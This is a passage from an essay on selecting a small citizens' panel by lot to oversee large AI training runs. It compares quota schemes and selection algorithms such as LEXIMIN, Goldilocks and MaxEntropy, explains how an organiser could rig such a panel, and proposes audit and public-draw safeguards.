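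Attitude quotas have political benefits. The official responsible for Climate Assembly UK told University College London that its representative share of sceptics was "invaluable in winning over our political doubters". But Involve's standard treats only demographic quotas as essential and attitude quotas as desirable "where relevant", while DemocracyNext mentions attitude quotas for "some occasions". FIDE warns that the public may suspect the organiser of arranging the result. It describes a partial safeguard used by Scotland's climate assembly, which copied its attitude question from the previous year's national survey and allotted seats in proportion to the survey's answers. A reader commenting on *Two views on Climate Assembly UK* (2020) rejects attitude quotas altogether, arguing that questionnaires are a poor guide to future beliefs, and would divide people only by objective interests,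 such as those of landlords and tenants.

Opinion quotas could help a keyholder panel more than an advisory assembly. In the earlier example, a fifth of the public but two-fifths of the pool is friendly. Limiting the panel to three friendly seats would cut the organiser's chance of a veto from 56 per cent to zero, if people described their opinions honestly and voted accordingly.

But quotas are also riskier for a panel with a veto. Imagine that 40 per cent of the public wants to stop all very large training runs. Their exact share of 12 seats is 4.8. If the organiser rounds up to five, opponents can block every run on their own, but if it rounds down to four, they need another member's vote. One seat would hardly matter in an assembly of 110 that only makes recommendations.

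Opinions are also hard to verify. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that quotas can cover groups such as right-leaning voters, but that volunteers report their own characteristics. An organiser can check someone's age against a passport but has no similar way to check their views on AI, so people could lie to get a seat. Honest volunteers may feel bound to vote in line with the opinion that got them chosen, even if the evidence about a particular run changes their minds. For a panel this small, it is safer to use opinion surveys only to audit the pool.

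### Reserving seats for public employees

Quotas that leave out opinions still affect which opinions the panel holds, because opinions vary with age, education and occupation. Suppose the organiser is a government agency, and 70 per cent of public employees in the pool are friendly to it, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. Public employees are a quarter of adults, so their proportional share is three seats. The agency reserves six or eight seats for them instead, arguing that people used to public service and official secrets make better keyholders.

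A panel with *m* public employees has 12 − *m* other members. Each public employee has a 70 per cent chance of being friendly, and each other member has a 20 per cent chance. If *X* and *Y* are the numbers of friendly people in the two groups, the chance of at least eight friendly members is the sum of P(*X* = *i*) × P(*Y* ≥ 8 − *i*) over every *i* from 0 to *m*.

| Seats reserved for public employees | Average number of friendly members | Chance of 5 or more (can block) | Chance of 8 or more (can approve) |
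|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.9 | 33% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 73% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 6.4 | 89% | 23.5% |

Increasing the reserved seats from three to eight makes the agency about 29 times as likely to control approvals. The agency can do this without changing the pool or the draw. Within the pool, all public employees have the same chance of selection as one another, as do all people outside the public sector.

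In this example, even with eight reserved seats, the agency would be unable to control approvals in three draws out of four. Quotas would give it a veto much more easily. With six reserved seats, which would be easier to justify than eight, it could block runs alone in nearly three draws out of four.

### Groups that quotas miss

Quotas on single characteristics do not guarantee that combinations of them are represented. Suppose women under 45, women over 45, men under 45 and men over 45 each make up a quarter of the public, and the quotas for a twelve-seat panel require six women, six men, six people under 45 and six people over 45. A panel of six women over 45 and six men under 45 meets all four quotas but has no younger women or older men, who together are half the public.

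Quotas for every combination would fix this, but there are too many combinations. The table for the imaginary country has 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, three times the number of seats. Climate Assembly UK's published categories allow 8,640 combinations for 110 seats. De Azevedo and Gölz say that organisers also often do not know how large such groups are in the population. Ebadian and Micha (2024), in *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation*, consider quotas for only some combinations, such as gender with race, and a separate quota for income. They point out that high-income Black women might still get no seat. *Boosting Sortition*, another version of the same paper, gives an example in which every single-characteristic quota is met but a third of the population has nobody on the panel.

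Ebadian and Micha propose an alternative without preset groups. Their algorithm measures how alike people are, divides the population into as many clusters of similar people as there are seats, and draws one person from each cluster while keeping everyone's overall chance equal. But somebody still has to define "alike", and an organiser who decides how much weight to give occupation or region would have much the same influence as one who writes the quotas. In its basic form, the method also assumes that everyone drawn will serve.

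### When no panel fits

Each extra quota rules out more panels, and sometimes none is left. De Azevedo and Gölz note that determining whether a valid panel exists is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. For real pools, software can usually find the answer. The Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit that selects assemblies, publishes a program that checks whether a valid panel exists before it selects anyone. If none exists, the program lists the smallest quota changes that would make one possible and stops, leaving a person to decide what to change.

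Suppose the agency has reserved six seats for public employees, and every public employee who volunteered has a degree. The table allows only five graduates, so no panel can meet both quotas. The agency could either reserve five seats for public employees or admit a sixth graduate. Both changes are small and easy to explain, but the second gives the agency twice as high a chance of controlling approvals as the first (7.6 per cent against 3.8) and a higher chance of a veto (73 per cent against 60).

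*Details of jury recruitment*, an appendix about a small British jury on climate change, shows how many such repairs one selection can require. No one from a rural area replied, so every member lived in a town or city. Nobody in the pool was "not at all concerned" about climate change, so the organisers tried to compensate with extra people who were "not very" concerned. They lost one of these before the start, and took fewer "very concerned" people and more "fairly concerned" ones instead. Some Conservative supporters then withdrew, which left Labour supporters with 30 per cent of the seats, against 24 per cent nationally. The organisers disclosed all this and considered the result within industry standards. Nothing suggests bad faith, but other organisers could have made different repairs and met the same standards.

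A panel of 12 makes the problem worse because each seat is 8.3 per cent of the panel, so a group with 4 per cent of the population must be either absent or at double its share. Climate Assembly UK gave seats to all 12 nations and regions of the UK, from four for Northern Ireland to 14 each for London and the South East. A panel of 12 could cover them all only by giving each one seat, although the South East has about five times Northern Ireland's population. FIDE puts the minimum at about 25 people even for a small community, and advises against adding criteria when the assembly is small. This is a reason to make the keyholder panel larger, but if the pool is skewed, a larger panel also has a higher risk of a captured veto.

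### Quotas as a limit on the organiser

A defender of quotas could reply that they restrain the organiser more than they help it. The quotas are public, and Involve says organisers should be able to show that the members match the census or similar data. Without quotas, an organiser can pass any skew in its pool on to the panel.

The public-employee example supports this reply. Suppose the agency has advertised the role mainly in government offices, and 60 per cent of the pool works for the state. Half the pool is then friendly to the agency. A plain draw gives the agency an 81 per cent chance of a veto and a 19 per cent chance of controlling approvals. A quota of three public employees, which matches their share in the census, cuts those chances to 33 per cent and 0.8 per cent, whereas a quota of eight helps the agency.

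Census figures can show that eight seats are too many, but not whether the quota table should include public employment. An agency with a skewed pool would leave it out, and the panel could still match the census on sex, age, education and region. A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either, because organisers often favour small groups on purpose. Involve recommends recruiting extra people from a small group so that no one has to represent it alone. Climate Assembly UK set aside five of its 110 seats for over-sampling. On a panel of 12, even one such seat could give a group the five members it needs to block.

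The restraint would hold only if the law fixed the quotas before anyone knew who was in the pool. In Flanigan and colleagues' 2020 model, organisers commit to the characteristics and limits before they send invitations. A keyholder organiser that already had the volunteers' details could test thousands of quota tables, pick the one that produced the friendliest panels, and think of a justification afterwards. The law should therefore name the characteristics, take the categories from the national statistics office, and state the formula that turns population shares into limits. It should also either ban over-sampling or name the groups that qualify. Legislators have their own views on AI, so any change to the quota table should apply only after the next panel has served.

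Citizens could set the quotas instead. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a council of 24 people who have served on earlier assemblies decides the size of each new one, within legal limits. But former keyholders who wrote the quotas would help choose their successors, as office-holders did in Florence.

The law also needs a written rule for relaxing quotas when no panel drawn from the pool can meet them all. The organiser should first send more invitations, so that it gains nothing by recruiting badly. If that fails, it should widen the limits one seat at a time in an order set in advance, and draw lots between changes that rank equally. It should publish the original quota table, the test result showing that no valid panel was possible, and every change, so that outsiders with access to the pool data can repeat the steps.

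British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform used a much simpler rule. *Choose Me* (Lubensky and Carson, 2013) describes how the organisers drew one man and one woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts. When most districts produced too few volunteers, the organisers kept the rule and asked the election agency for more names, which raised the number of invitations from 15,800 to 23,034. A keyholder panel could use the same rule with six regions. This would leave the organiser almost nothing to decide, but it would not correct a pool with too many graduates or government staff. If a public agency runs the lottery, the law should add a quota for public employees at their census share, because the agency can recruit them most easily.

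## Algorithms that choose the panel

An organiser with a pool and a quota table has to find 12 people who together meet every quota. With many volunteers and many quotas, nobody can do this by hand. Climate Assembly UK, for example, had to fill 110 seats from 1,727 volunteers, according to Scientific American's *Citizens' Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*. Organisers therefore use software. Several programs can meet the same quotas but give volunteers very different chances of a seat.

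### What the quotas leave open

As the previous section explained, it can be hard to tell whether any valid panel exists. De Azevedo and Gölz add that this can happen with only three characteristics, and that a valid panel can be hard to find even if one is guaranteed to exist.

The opposite problem is that there are usually far too many valid panels to list. A pool of 120 contains about 10 quadrillion possible groups of 12. If 6 per cent of them meet the quotas, as in the imaginary country's table, about 600 trillion panels are valid. A selection program gives each valid panel *P* a probability λ(*P*), and these probabilities add up to 1. The selection probability of person *i* is then

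π(*i*) = the sum of λ(*P*) over all valid panels *P* that include *i*.

The selection probabilities of everyone in the pool add up to the number of seats, so with 12 seats and 120 volunteers the average is 10 per cent. The quotas determine which panels are valid, and the algorithm determines how likely each of them is to be chosen.

In the Sortition Foundation's *Sortition Algorithms Documentation*, the organiser chooses the algorithm with one line in a settings file. The default is "maximin", and the alternatives are "nash", "leximin" and "legacy". The page for a recent release, *sortition-algorithms*, adds "diversimax". As de Azevedo and Gölz describe it, Diversimax always selects the same panel from a given pool, the one that scores highest on a measure of diversity. An organiser that chose it would not be running a lottery, because anyone with the pool file could work out the keyholders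 in advance, and anyone able to edit the file could change them. The public would see 12 names that met the quotas and could not tell from them which setting the organiser had used.

### Legacy and the people it almost never picks

The Sortition Foundation's older program, now called Legacy, fills the panel one seat at a time. It looks for people whose selection seems unlikely to violate a quota later, picks one of them at random, updates the number of places left in each category, and repeats. If it can no longer meet the quotas, it starts again. Flanigan and colleagues noted in 2020 that programs of this type may need many attempts.

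The selection probabilities in Legacy result from the program's steps, and nobody sets them directly. The only way to learn them is to run the program thousands of times and count how often each volunteer is selected. Flanigan and colleagues did this in a 2021 study of ten real pools, running the program 10,000 times on each. In nine of the pools, at least one volunteer had almost no chance of selection. The table compares Legacy with LEXIMIN, the replacement they proposed, on five of the ten pools.

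| Seats and pool | Average chance | Lowest chance under Legacy | Lowest chance under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from 250 | 8.0% | at most 0.17% | 4.0% |
| 24 from 70 | 34.3% | at most 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 30 from 239 | 12.6% | at most 0.09% | 5.1% |
| 44 from 161 | 27.3% | at most 0.15% | 8.6% |
| 110 from 1,727 | 6.4% | at most 0.03% | 2.6% |

The unlucky volunteers tended to have several characteristics that were overrepresented in the pool. Flanigan and colleagues scored each volunteer by dividing each characteristic's share of the pool by its share of the panel under the quotas, then multiplying the results. Suppose 60 per cent of a keyholder pool are graduates and 40 per cent live in the capital region, while the middle of the quota range is four graduates (0.33 of the panel) and two people from the capital (0.17). A graduate from the capital then scores (0.60 ÷ 0.33) × (0.40 ÷ 0.17),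 or about 4.3. People with the highest scores consistently had some of the lowest chances of selection, typically less than a hundredth of the average. They were probably also more willing than average to volunteer, but this could not make up the difference. When 2 to 5 per cent of those invited say yes, even someone certain to volunteer is only 20 to 50 times as likely as average to do so.

Legacy appeared to exclude only people with many over-represented characteristics at once, not broad groups such as young women. An organiser would find it hard to use this against its opponents as a group. But if it knew a particular volunteer's profile, it could keep that person out by recruiting more people of the same type, without breaking any rule.

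### LEXIMIN

LEXIMIN starts from the selection probabilities and works back to the panels. Among all lotteries over valid panels, it finds those in which the lowest selection probability is as high as possible:

maximise over λ: the minimum of π(*i*) over everyone in the pool.

If several lotteries tie for the highest minimum selection probability, leximin picks the one with the highest second-lowest probability, then the highest third-lowest, and so on. The Sortition Foundation's default setting, maximin, only maximizes the lowest probability.

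The program can't list 600 trillion panels, so it uses a technique called column generation:

1. It starts with a short list of valid panels.
2. It calculates the fairest lottery that uses only the panels on the list.
3. It searches for the valid panel that would improve that lottery most, generally one with many people whose chances are still low.
4. It adds this panel to the list and returns to step 2.
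5. When the best panel it can find is already on the list, no fairer lottery exists. The program then draws one panel at random, with the probabilities it has calculated.

This works because fairness depends only on the selection probabilities, and each person in the pool has just one. Carathéodory's theorem implies that a short list of panels, at most 121 for 120 volunteers, is always enough to reach the fairest probabilities.

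In the ten pools, the lowest chance any volunteer had of being selected under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 per cent of the average. In the median pool, 46 per cent of volunteers had a lower chance under Legacy than anyone had under LEXIMIN. By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels.

### Goldilocks

LEXIMIN does almost nothing to limit high selection probabilities. It will put one volunteer on every possible panel if that is the only way to raise the lowest chance from 2 to 3 per cent. This is dangerous for a keyholder panel because anyone who could run the program on the pool file could identify one future keyholder before the draw and bribe or threaten them.

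*Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* proposes an algorithm called Goldilocks, which penalises chances that are too high as well as chances that are too low. It uses the same column generation but minimises

max(π) ÷ avg(π) + γ × avg(π) ÷ min(π),

where max, avg and min are the highest, average and lowest selection probabilities in the pool. The number γ sets how much low probabilities matter compared with high ones, and the paper mostly uses γ = 1. Suppose the average is 10 per cent and there are two possible lotteries. In the first, chances range from 5 to 50 per cent, for a score of 5 + 2 = 7. In the second they range from 3 to 30 per cent, for a score of about 3 + 3.3 = 6.3. Goldilocks prefers the second, whereas LEXIMIN prefers the first because its lowest chance is higher.

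In seven of nine real pools, Goldilocks brought both the lowest and highest chances of selection within 10 per cent of the best possible. In the hardest pool, the highest chance was 3.5 times the best possible under LEXIMIN and 1.38 times under Goldilocks, but the lowest chance under Goldilocks was 30 per cent below LEXIMIN's. An algorithm that only minimised the highest chance gave at least one person no chance of selection in eight of the nine pools.

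### Equal chances do not prevent capture

LEXIMIN and Goldilocks both evaluate a lottery by each person's chance of selection. For keyholders, who ends up on the panel together matters more. Suppose a pool has 24 volunteers, 12 of them friendly to the organiser. The organiser tosses a coin to choose between a panel of those 12 and a panel of the other 12. Every volunteer has a 50 per cent chance of a seat, so the lottery is perfectly fair by both standards, but the organiser also has a 50 per cent chance of controlling every approval.

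If the organiser instead draws 12 of the 24 at random, each volunteer again has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. There are 2,704,156 possible panels, and 297,926 of them have eight or more friendly members, so the organiser's chance of controlling approvals is 11 per cent.

An organiser could do better than the coin toss. Suppose it splits the friendly people into three groups of four, and does the same with the others. It then makes three panels, each with two friendly groups and one of the other groups, so that each friendly group is on two panels and each of the others is on one. A fourth panel contains the 12 people who are not friendly. If the organiser draws one of the four panels at random, everyone still has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. But three of the panels have eight friendly members, so the organiser controls approvals 75 per cent of the time. This is the most it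 can achieve with equal chances, because equal chances mean that the panel has six friendly members on average.

A plain random draw from this pool already gives the organiser at least five friendly members, enough for a veto, 89 per cent of the time, so the coin toss would make a veto less likely. An organiser that only wanted a veto could guarantee it by using panels with exactly six friendly members each, and every volunteer would still have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen.

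An unrigged program would not be designed to produce these lotteries, since it has no data on loyalty. But de Azevedo and Gölz warn that column generation uses so few panels that whether some volunteers are selected depends closely on whether others are. Many different lotteries also give the same individual chances, and technical details of the program determine which one it uses. An organiser that knew the volunteers could change those details, look at the resulting panels and keep the version it preferred. If it published a list of 1,000 equally likely panels, as some organisers do, volunteers could count how often they appeared, but each would appear 500 times in all of these examples.

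### MaxEntropy

De Azevedo and Gölz's own algorithm, MaxEntropy, gives every valid panel the same probability. Its definition is simple:

1. Draw the required number of people from the pool at random.
2. Check whether they meet all the quotas.
3. If they do, they are the panel. If not, put everyone back and draw again.

Each valid panel is equally likely to be the first to pass. The name comes from information theory, where the entropy of a lottery, −Σ λ(*P*) log λ(*P*), measures how unpredictable it is. Entropy is highest when all probabilities are equal. Only one lottery has this property, so the pool and the quotas determine it.

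For most real assemblies, drawing panels and rejecting invalid ones would take far too long. MaxEntropy gets the same result by counting valid panels. It goes through the pool one person at a time and calculates how many valid panels are still possible with that person and how many without. If 300 million are possible with them and 700 million without, it includes them with probability 30 per cent. Counting with every quota often needs too much memory, so the program counts with as many quotas as it can and rejects any panel that breaks the remaining quotas.

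De Azevedo and Gölz tested it on 86 real lotteries from Britain, Canada, Australia and elsewhere, and it produced a panel in 78 of them. The eight lotteries where it failed all had at least eight characteristics, and most had large panels. The table below compares the algorithms on the lotteries that all of them could handle, 47 for the first three measures and 39 for the last. The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same chance of being chosen. The last column measures how many different combinations of characteristics appear on a panel, so a higher number means a more diverse panel.

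| Algorithm | Lowest chance (average) | Highest chance (average) | Gini coefficient | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legacy | 2.1% | 87.6% | 0.505 | 0.908 |
| LEXIMIN | 8.0% | 97.5% | 0.441 | 0.823 |
| Goldilocks | 7.7% | 95.8% | 0.443 | 0.830 |
| MaxEntropy | 3.4% | 90.9% | 0.478 | 0.914 |

MaxEntropy is therefore less fair to individuals than LEXIMIN or Goldilocks, but its panels are more varied. In the median lottery, its lowest chance of selection was 0.8 per cent, compared with 5.2 per cent for LEXIMIN.

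In a test more relevant to keyholders, De Azevedo and Gölz removed the quotas for one characteristic, such as age, ran each algorithm, and checked how often the panel still met those quotas. They did this 554 times, with different lotteries and characteristics. LEXIMIN and Goldilocks often had no chance of meeting the missing quotas, because none of the few panels they used met them. MaxEntropy always has some chance if a suitable panel exists. Friendliness to the organiser is also a characteristic without a quota, so this test is the closest available evidence on how the algorithms would treat it.

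A variant called FairMaxEntropy combines the two aims. It takes LEXIMIN's or Goldilocks's selection probabilities as targets and spreads the lottery over as many panels as those targets allow. Its diversity scores were 0.910 and 0.908, almost as high as MaxEntropy's, so the low diversity of the older programs comes from column generation, not from fairness. But it is much slower, and handled only 48 of the 86 lotteries within the time limits with LEXIMIN's targets and 43 with Goldilocks's.

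A panel of 12 makes all this much easier. With the imaginary country's quotas and a balanced pool, the draw-and-reject method would need about 16 draws on average. If three-fifths of the pool were graduates, it would need about 65. A laptop can do that in a fraction of a second, with a program short enough for any competent programmer to check. An assembly that cares most about equal opportunity may still prefer LEXIMIN. For keyholders, the greater danger is that the organiser picks a convenient lottery, which the draw-and-reject method prevents.

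None of these algorithms fully corrects a skewed pool, because each can seat any number of people between a quota's minimum and maximum. If the quota allows two to four public employees, and the agency from the previous section has filled 60 per cent of its pool with them, LEXIMIN and Goldilocks would always seat four, since public employees have the lowest chances of selection and a fourth seat raises those chances. MaxEntropy would seat four about 77 per cent of the time, because there are more ways to choose four people from a large group than two or three. The agency's chance of a veto would be 46 per cent with LEXIMIN or Goldilocks and 43 per cent with MaxEntropy, but 33 per cent if the law required exactly three public employees, so the width of this quota matters more than the choice between these algorithms.

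### Volunteers who lie about themselves

Whatever the algorithm, quotas give people from groups that are scarce in the pool a better chance of selection, which rewards others for falsely claiming to belong to those groups. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a climate panel with two seats for people less concerned about climate change and eight for people more concerned. Only four of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. An honest volunteer from the other 96 has an 8 in 96 chance of a seat, about 8 per cent. If that person claims to be less concerned, they become one of five people competing for two seats, and their chance rises to 40 per cent. If they are selected, people who really are less concerned get only one of their two seats.

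With LEXIMIN, a single lie can guarantee a seat. Suppose a 12-person keyholder panel must have six graduates and six non-graduates, and also six people who use AI at work and six who don't. The 120 volunteers are 100 graduates who use AI, ten graduates who don't, and ten non-graduates who do. To meet the quotas, the panel must have as many graduates who use AI as non-graduates who don't. The pool has no non-graduates who don't use AI, so the 100 graduates who do have no chance of being chosen.

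Now one of those graduates pretends to be a non-graduate who doesn't use AI. A panel can include one of the other 99, but only if it also includes the liar. These 99 people have the lowest chances in the pool, so LEXIMIN raises their chances as far as it can by putting the liar on every panel. The liar's chance goes from zero to 100 per cent, and the other 99 get about 1 per cent each.

Flanigan and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the pool is. In their experiments on real pools, LEXIMIN remained highly vulnerable even when they duplicated every volunteer until the pool was at least 100 times the size of the panel. A liar needed to know only which value of each characteristic was scarcest in the pool compared with the population, and then claim it. Organisers have told researchers that the people they suspect of lying do roughly this. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust,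 and Transparent Sortition*, such people tend to claim membership of marginalised groups, choose characteristics that are hard to check, and act alone.

Goldilocks and MaxEntropy both have mathematical guarantees against lying, but the guarantees hold only for large pools. For Goldilocks, if *c* people lie in a pool of *n*, no liar can gain more than an amount proportional to √*c* ÷ *n*, or to 1 ÷ (*m* − *c*) if that is larger, where *m* is the size of the smallest group of volunteers with identical characteristics. The proof assumes that every honest volunteer could sit on at least one valid panel, that *m* is larger than the panel, and that the number of liars is at most *m* minus the panel size. The imaginary country's quota table has 36 combinations of characteristics. If all of them appeared in the pool, each would need at least 13 people, so the pool would need at least 468 people,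 far more than the 120 it has.

For MaxEntropy, de Azevedo and Gölz assume that a valid panel can be built entirely from common types of volunteer. A type is common if its members make up at least a share κ of the pool, plus as many extra people as there are seats. Nobody's chance of selection can then exceed *k* ÷ (κ^*k* × *n*), where *k* is the number of seats and *n* is the size of the pool. This limit falls in inverse proportion to the size of the pool, the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve. But for 12 seats and κ = 0.2, it drops below 100 per cent only when the pool has nearly three billion people. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for a pool of realistic size, although MaxEntropy does much better than the limit in practice.

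We can see the difference by calculating the liar's chance in the AI-at-work example for the original pool and for pools 10 and 100 times as large with the same proportions.

| Pool | LEXIMIN | Goldilocks | MaxEntropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,200 | 100% | 32% | 80% |
| 12,000 | 100% | 10% | 27% |

The example is extreme, and it breaks the assumption behind the Goldilocks guarantee because the 100 graduates had no chance of selection before the lie. Even so, it shows that changing the algorithm barely helps with a pool of 120. A pool of 12,000 would help, but at a 5 per cent response rate it would take 240,000 invitations.

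These lies matter more if the organiser is behind them, because it can see which types of people are missing from the pool, while an ordinary volunteer can only guess. It could tell a friend which answers to give, or accept a late application from somebody with the right profile. The best defence is to set quotas only on characteristics that documents can prove, and to check the documents before the draw. The organiser should also have to calculate each volunteer's selection probability before the draw. If anyone's is above, say, 50 per cent, it should first recruit more people of that type.

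### Auditing the software

An auditor should be able to repeat the selection and get the same 12 people. This requires four things.

The first is the exact program. As with the quotas, the law should name the algorithm before the organiser sends any invitations. The organiser should then publish the code and the version number. The Sortition Foundation already does much of this. The page for version 0.12.7 of its package lists a fingerprint (hash) of each file, which changes if anyone alters the file, and a signed record of the source code used to build the release. LEXIMIN is harder to audit than the other options because it relies on Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that requires a licence. When several lotteries are equally fair, a different version of such a program might also return a different one, so the organiser should publish the full lottery that LEXIMIN calculated as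 well as the code. MaxEntropy, which De Azevedo and Gölz have released as open source, needs no commercial software. The same rules should apply to the program that picks alternates. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate algorithm for that task.

The organiser must also fix the inputs: the pool file, the quota table and every setting. For example, the Sortition Foundation's program has an option that stops two people from the same address serving together, and switching it on changes which panels are valid. Sorting the names in the file differently can also make the program select different people, even if it starts from the same random number.

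That starting number is called the seed. Computers generate "random" choices by calculation, so the same seed and the same inputs always give the same result. The Sortition Foundation's program lets the organiser enter any seed. If 40 per cent of the pool is friendly, an organiser that tried different seeds would need about 18 attempts on average to get at least eight friendly keyholders. The seed therefore has to come from a source the organiser does not control, and only after the inputs are final.

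Finally, several independent groups should rerun the program. One run with the official seed should reproduce the panel exactly. They should then run it perhaps 10,000 times with other seeds, enough to estimate a 10 per cent chance of selection to within about 0.6 percentage points. They should also count how often the panel contains five or eight members of the same group, such as public employees or people recruited in the same week, because individual chances alone would not have exposed the two-panel lottery.

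Privacy limits who can do these reruns. Researchers must request access to the pool data in the 2021 study by Flanigan and colleagues, because the data could identify participants. Publishing a list of potential keyholders would be more dangerous, because criminals and foreign governments would know whom to approach. The organiser could give the full file to a few auditors chosen by different institutions and publish only its hash, so that everyone could confirm the auditors had received the same file.

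Such an audit can show that the program followed the rules on the data it received, but not whether the volunteers told the truth, whether the organiser coached some of them, or why the quota table includes some characteristics and not others. It also can't detect names that disappeared before the file became final, as most of Kent County's jury list did.

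## Drawing lots in public

A software audit convinces people who can read code or who trust someone who can, and a physical draw in public can convince everyone else. Spectators who see ten similar balls tumble in a clear drum need no mathematics to accept that nobody chose the one that came out. They can watch Dowlen's blind break, the moment when human judgement stops, which normally happens inside a computer. But they learn only that chance picked a number, and somebody else had already decided what each number stood for.

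In the fourth century BC, the Athenians chose jurors with a kleroterion, a stone slab with rows of slots. An official pushed the candidates' name tickets into the slots, and black and white balls ran down a tube at the side. Each ball decided for a whole row of candidates, who served if it was white and went home if it was black. According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a text from Aristotle's school, the city also drew lots to choose who inserted the tickets, so that nobody could do the job every time and cheat.

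### A thousand numbered panels

A drum can't apply quotas. If an organiser drew 12 names from one, the result would usually break at least one of them. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia, in *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, describe a method that leaves the quotas to software and uses the drum only to choose among finished panels:

1. The software produces 1,000 valid panels from the pool, numbered 000 to 999. Some may be duplicates.
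2. The organiser publishes a list of who is on each panel, with codes instead of names.
3. Anyone can count how often a code appears. A volunteer on 83 of the 1,000 panels has an 8.3 per cent chance of a seat.
4. Lottery machines pick the three digits of the winning number, one at a time.

Flanigan and colleagues call a selection transparent if observers can understand each person's chance of being chosen and verify that the draw follows those chances, without reasoning hard about probability. Observers do the first by counting codes and the second by watching the balls. Organisers in Michigan tried the method in 2020, and practitioners now usually draw from 1,000 panels, according to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*.

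The list can't reproduce every lottery exactly. LEXIMIN, for example, calculates a probability for each of a fairly small number of panels. If a panel's probability is 1.37 per cent, it has to appear either 13 or 14 times in a list of 1,000. Flanigan and colleagues proved that an organiser can round these numbers so that nobody's chance of selection changes by more than *k* ÷ *m*, where *k* is the number of seats and *m* the number of panels on the list. For 12 keyholders and 1,000 panels, that is 1.2 percentage points. In tests on 11 real pools, the rounding hardly changed anyone's chance.

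This rounding does not work for MaxEntropy, which gives every valid panel the same probability and so has far too many panels to list. De Azevedo and Gölz instead run the program *m* times and put each result on the list. The error then shrinks only in proportion to 1 ÷ √*m*. In a pool of *n* people, the chance is at least 1 − δ that nobody's selection probability on the list is wrong by more than

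√((ln(2*n*) + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2*m*).

In the paper's example, with a pool of 1,000 and a list of 10,000 panels, the largest error has at most a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 2.5 percentage points. The table applies both results to 12 keyholders and a pool of 120.

| Panels on the list | Largest error after rounding | Largest error after sampling (99% certain) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 points | 22 points |
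| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.12 points | 2.2 points |

The average volunteer has a 10 per cent chance, so a guarantee that the error won't exceed 7.1 points is weak. Typical errors are smaller. If everyone's true chance were 10 per cent, the luckiest of the 120 volunteers would appear on about 125 of 1,000 sampled panels and the unluckiest on about 75. With 10,000 panels, their chances would be about 10.8 and 9.2 per cent. Using 10,000 panels means drawing one more digit, so a keyholder organiser that uses MaxEntropy has little reason to stop at 1,000.

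De Azevedo and Gölz point out that sampling many panels and then picking one at random is equivalent to sampling a single panel. If the organiser really did sample the list of panels, volunteers who miss out do so by chance and not because of the organiser, but spectators do not see that sampling take place.

### Who wrote the list

Counting codes shows only each volunteer's chance of being chosen, and those chances can be equal even when the organiser has rigged the panels. Suppose 48 of the 120 volunteers are friendly. If we ignore quotas, an honestly sampled list of 1,000 panels would include about 48 panels with eight or more friendly members. An organiser that wrote the list itself could put exactly eight friendly people on 600 panels and none on the other 400, and every volunteer would still appear exactly 100 times.

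Auditors who reran the approved program would expose such a list. An organiser that used the program but secretly generated 1,000 lists and kept the friendliest would gain much less. Luck largely averages out over a long list, so its best list would have only roughly 70 panels with eight or more friendly members, instead of 48. If the organiser used a computer to pick just one panel, the same trick would almost certainly give it control of approvals within 1,000 attempts.

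The codes protect volunteers' privacy, but they also prevent the public from checking that each code belongs to a real person and that nobody has two. An organiser could even decide after the draw who "number 57" was. Before the draw, therefore, each volunteer should learn their own code, and the organiser should publish a hash of the file that links codes to names. Auditors with access to the names can check for duplicates and invented people.

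Telling volunteers their chances also creates a risk of vote-selling. Someone who finds their code on half the panels knows their future vote is worth money and can offer to sell it. The gap between publishing the list and drawing the number should therefore be only as long as auditors need to finish their work.

### The Bundestag's draw

In 2023 the German parliament, the Bundestag, used a list of this kind for its first citizens' assembly, which had 160 members and advised on food policy. The Bundestag's *So funktioniert die Auslosung* (2023) set out the procedure seven weeks before the final draw. The draw had quotas for state, size of municipality, age, sex, education and diet. The organisers included diet because they expected vegetarians and vegans to volunteer in disproportionate numbers. Those two groups were to receive 19 seats, in line with their 12 per cent share of the population.

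In an earlier step, on 25 April, a computer rather than a drum picked 84 municipalities whose residents would receive invitations. It used a random number from a beacon, a public service that issues new random numbers on a schedule. The US standards agency NIST runs this one. At about 2 p.m., the parliament's administration told the responsible members that it would use the number for 4 p.m. Nobody could know that number in advance, and the administration could not quietly switch to a later one if it disliked the result.

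According to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023), 19,327 people received invitations and 2,220 of them, or 11.5 per cent, volunteered. Software then compiled 1,000 panels. On 21 July the president of the Bundestag, Bärbel Bas, drew number 187 in public. The Bundestag planned to send each volunteer the numbers of all their panels a few days earlier, so they could watch the live broadcast and know at once whether they had a seat.

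Bas, the most visible person in the process, had the least influence on it. Parliament had set the criteria, and the Bundestag's *Random sampling* names the nexus Institute and the Sortition Foundation as the contractors that carried out the selection. The average volunteer was on 72 of the 1,000 panels. But the plan does not mention publishing a full anonymised list, and without one, a volunteer who counted only 40 could not tell whether similar people were on more.

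The mathematical guarantee would not have reassured that volunteer either. With 160 seats and 1,000 panels, the guaranteed limit, *k* ÷ *m*, is 16 percentage points, more than twice the average chance of 7.2 per cent. Rounding usually does far better than its guarantee, but the public needs the list to check that it did.

The number of municipalities also differs: it is 84 in the plan but 82 in the account of the draw. The reason is probably innocent, since according to the plan some registration offices might not supply addresses in time, although the plan also provided for substitutes. Nobody could have noticed the difference by watching the drum.

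### The draft lottery of 1969

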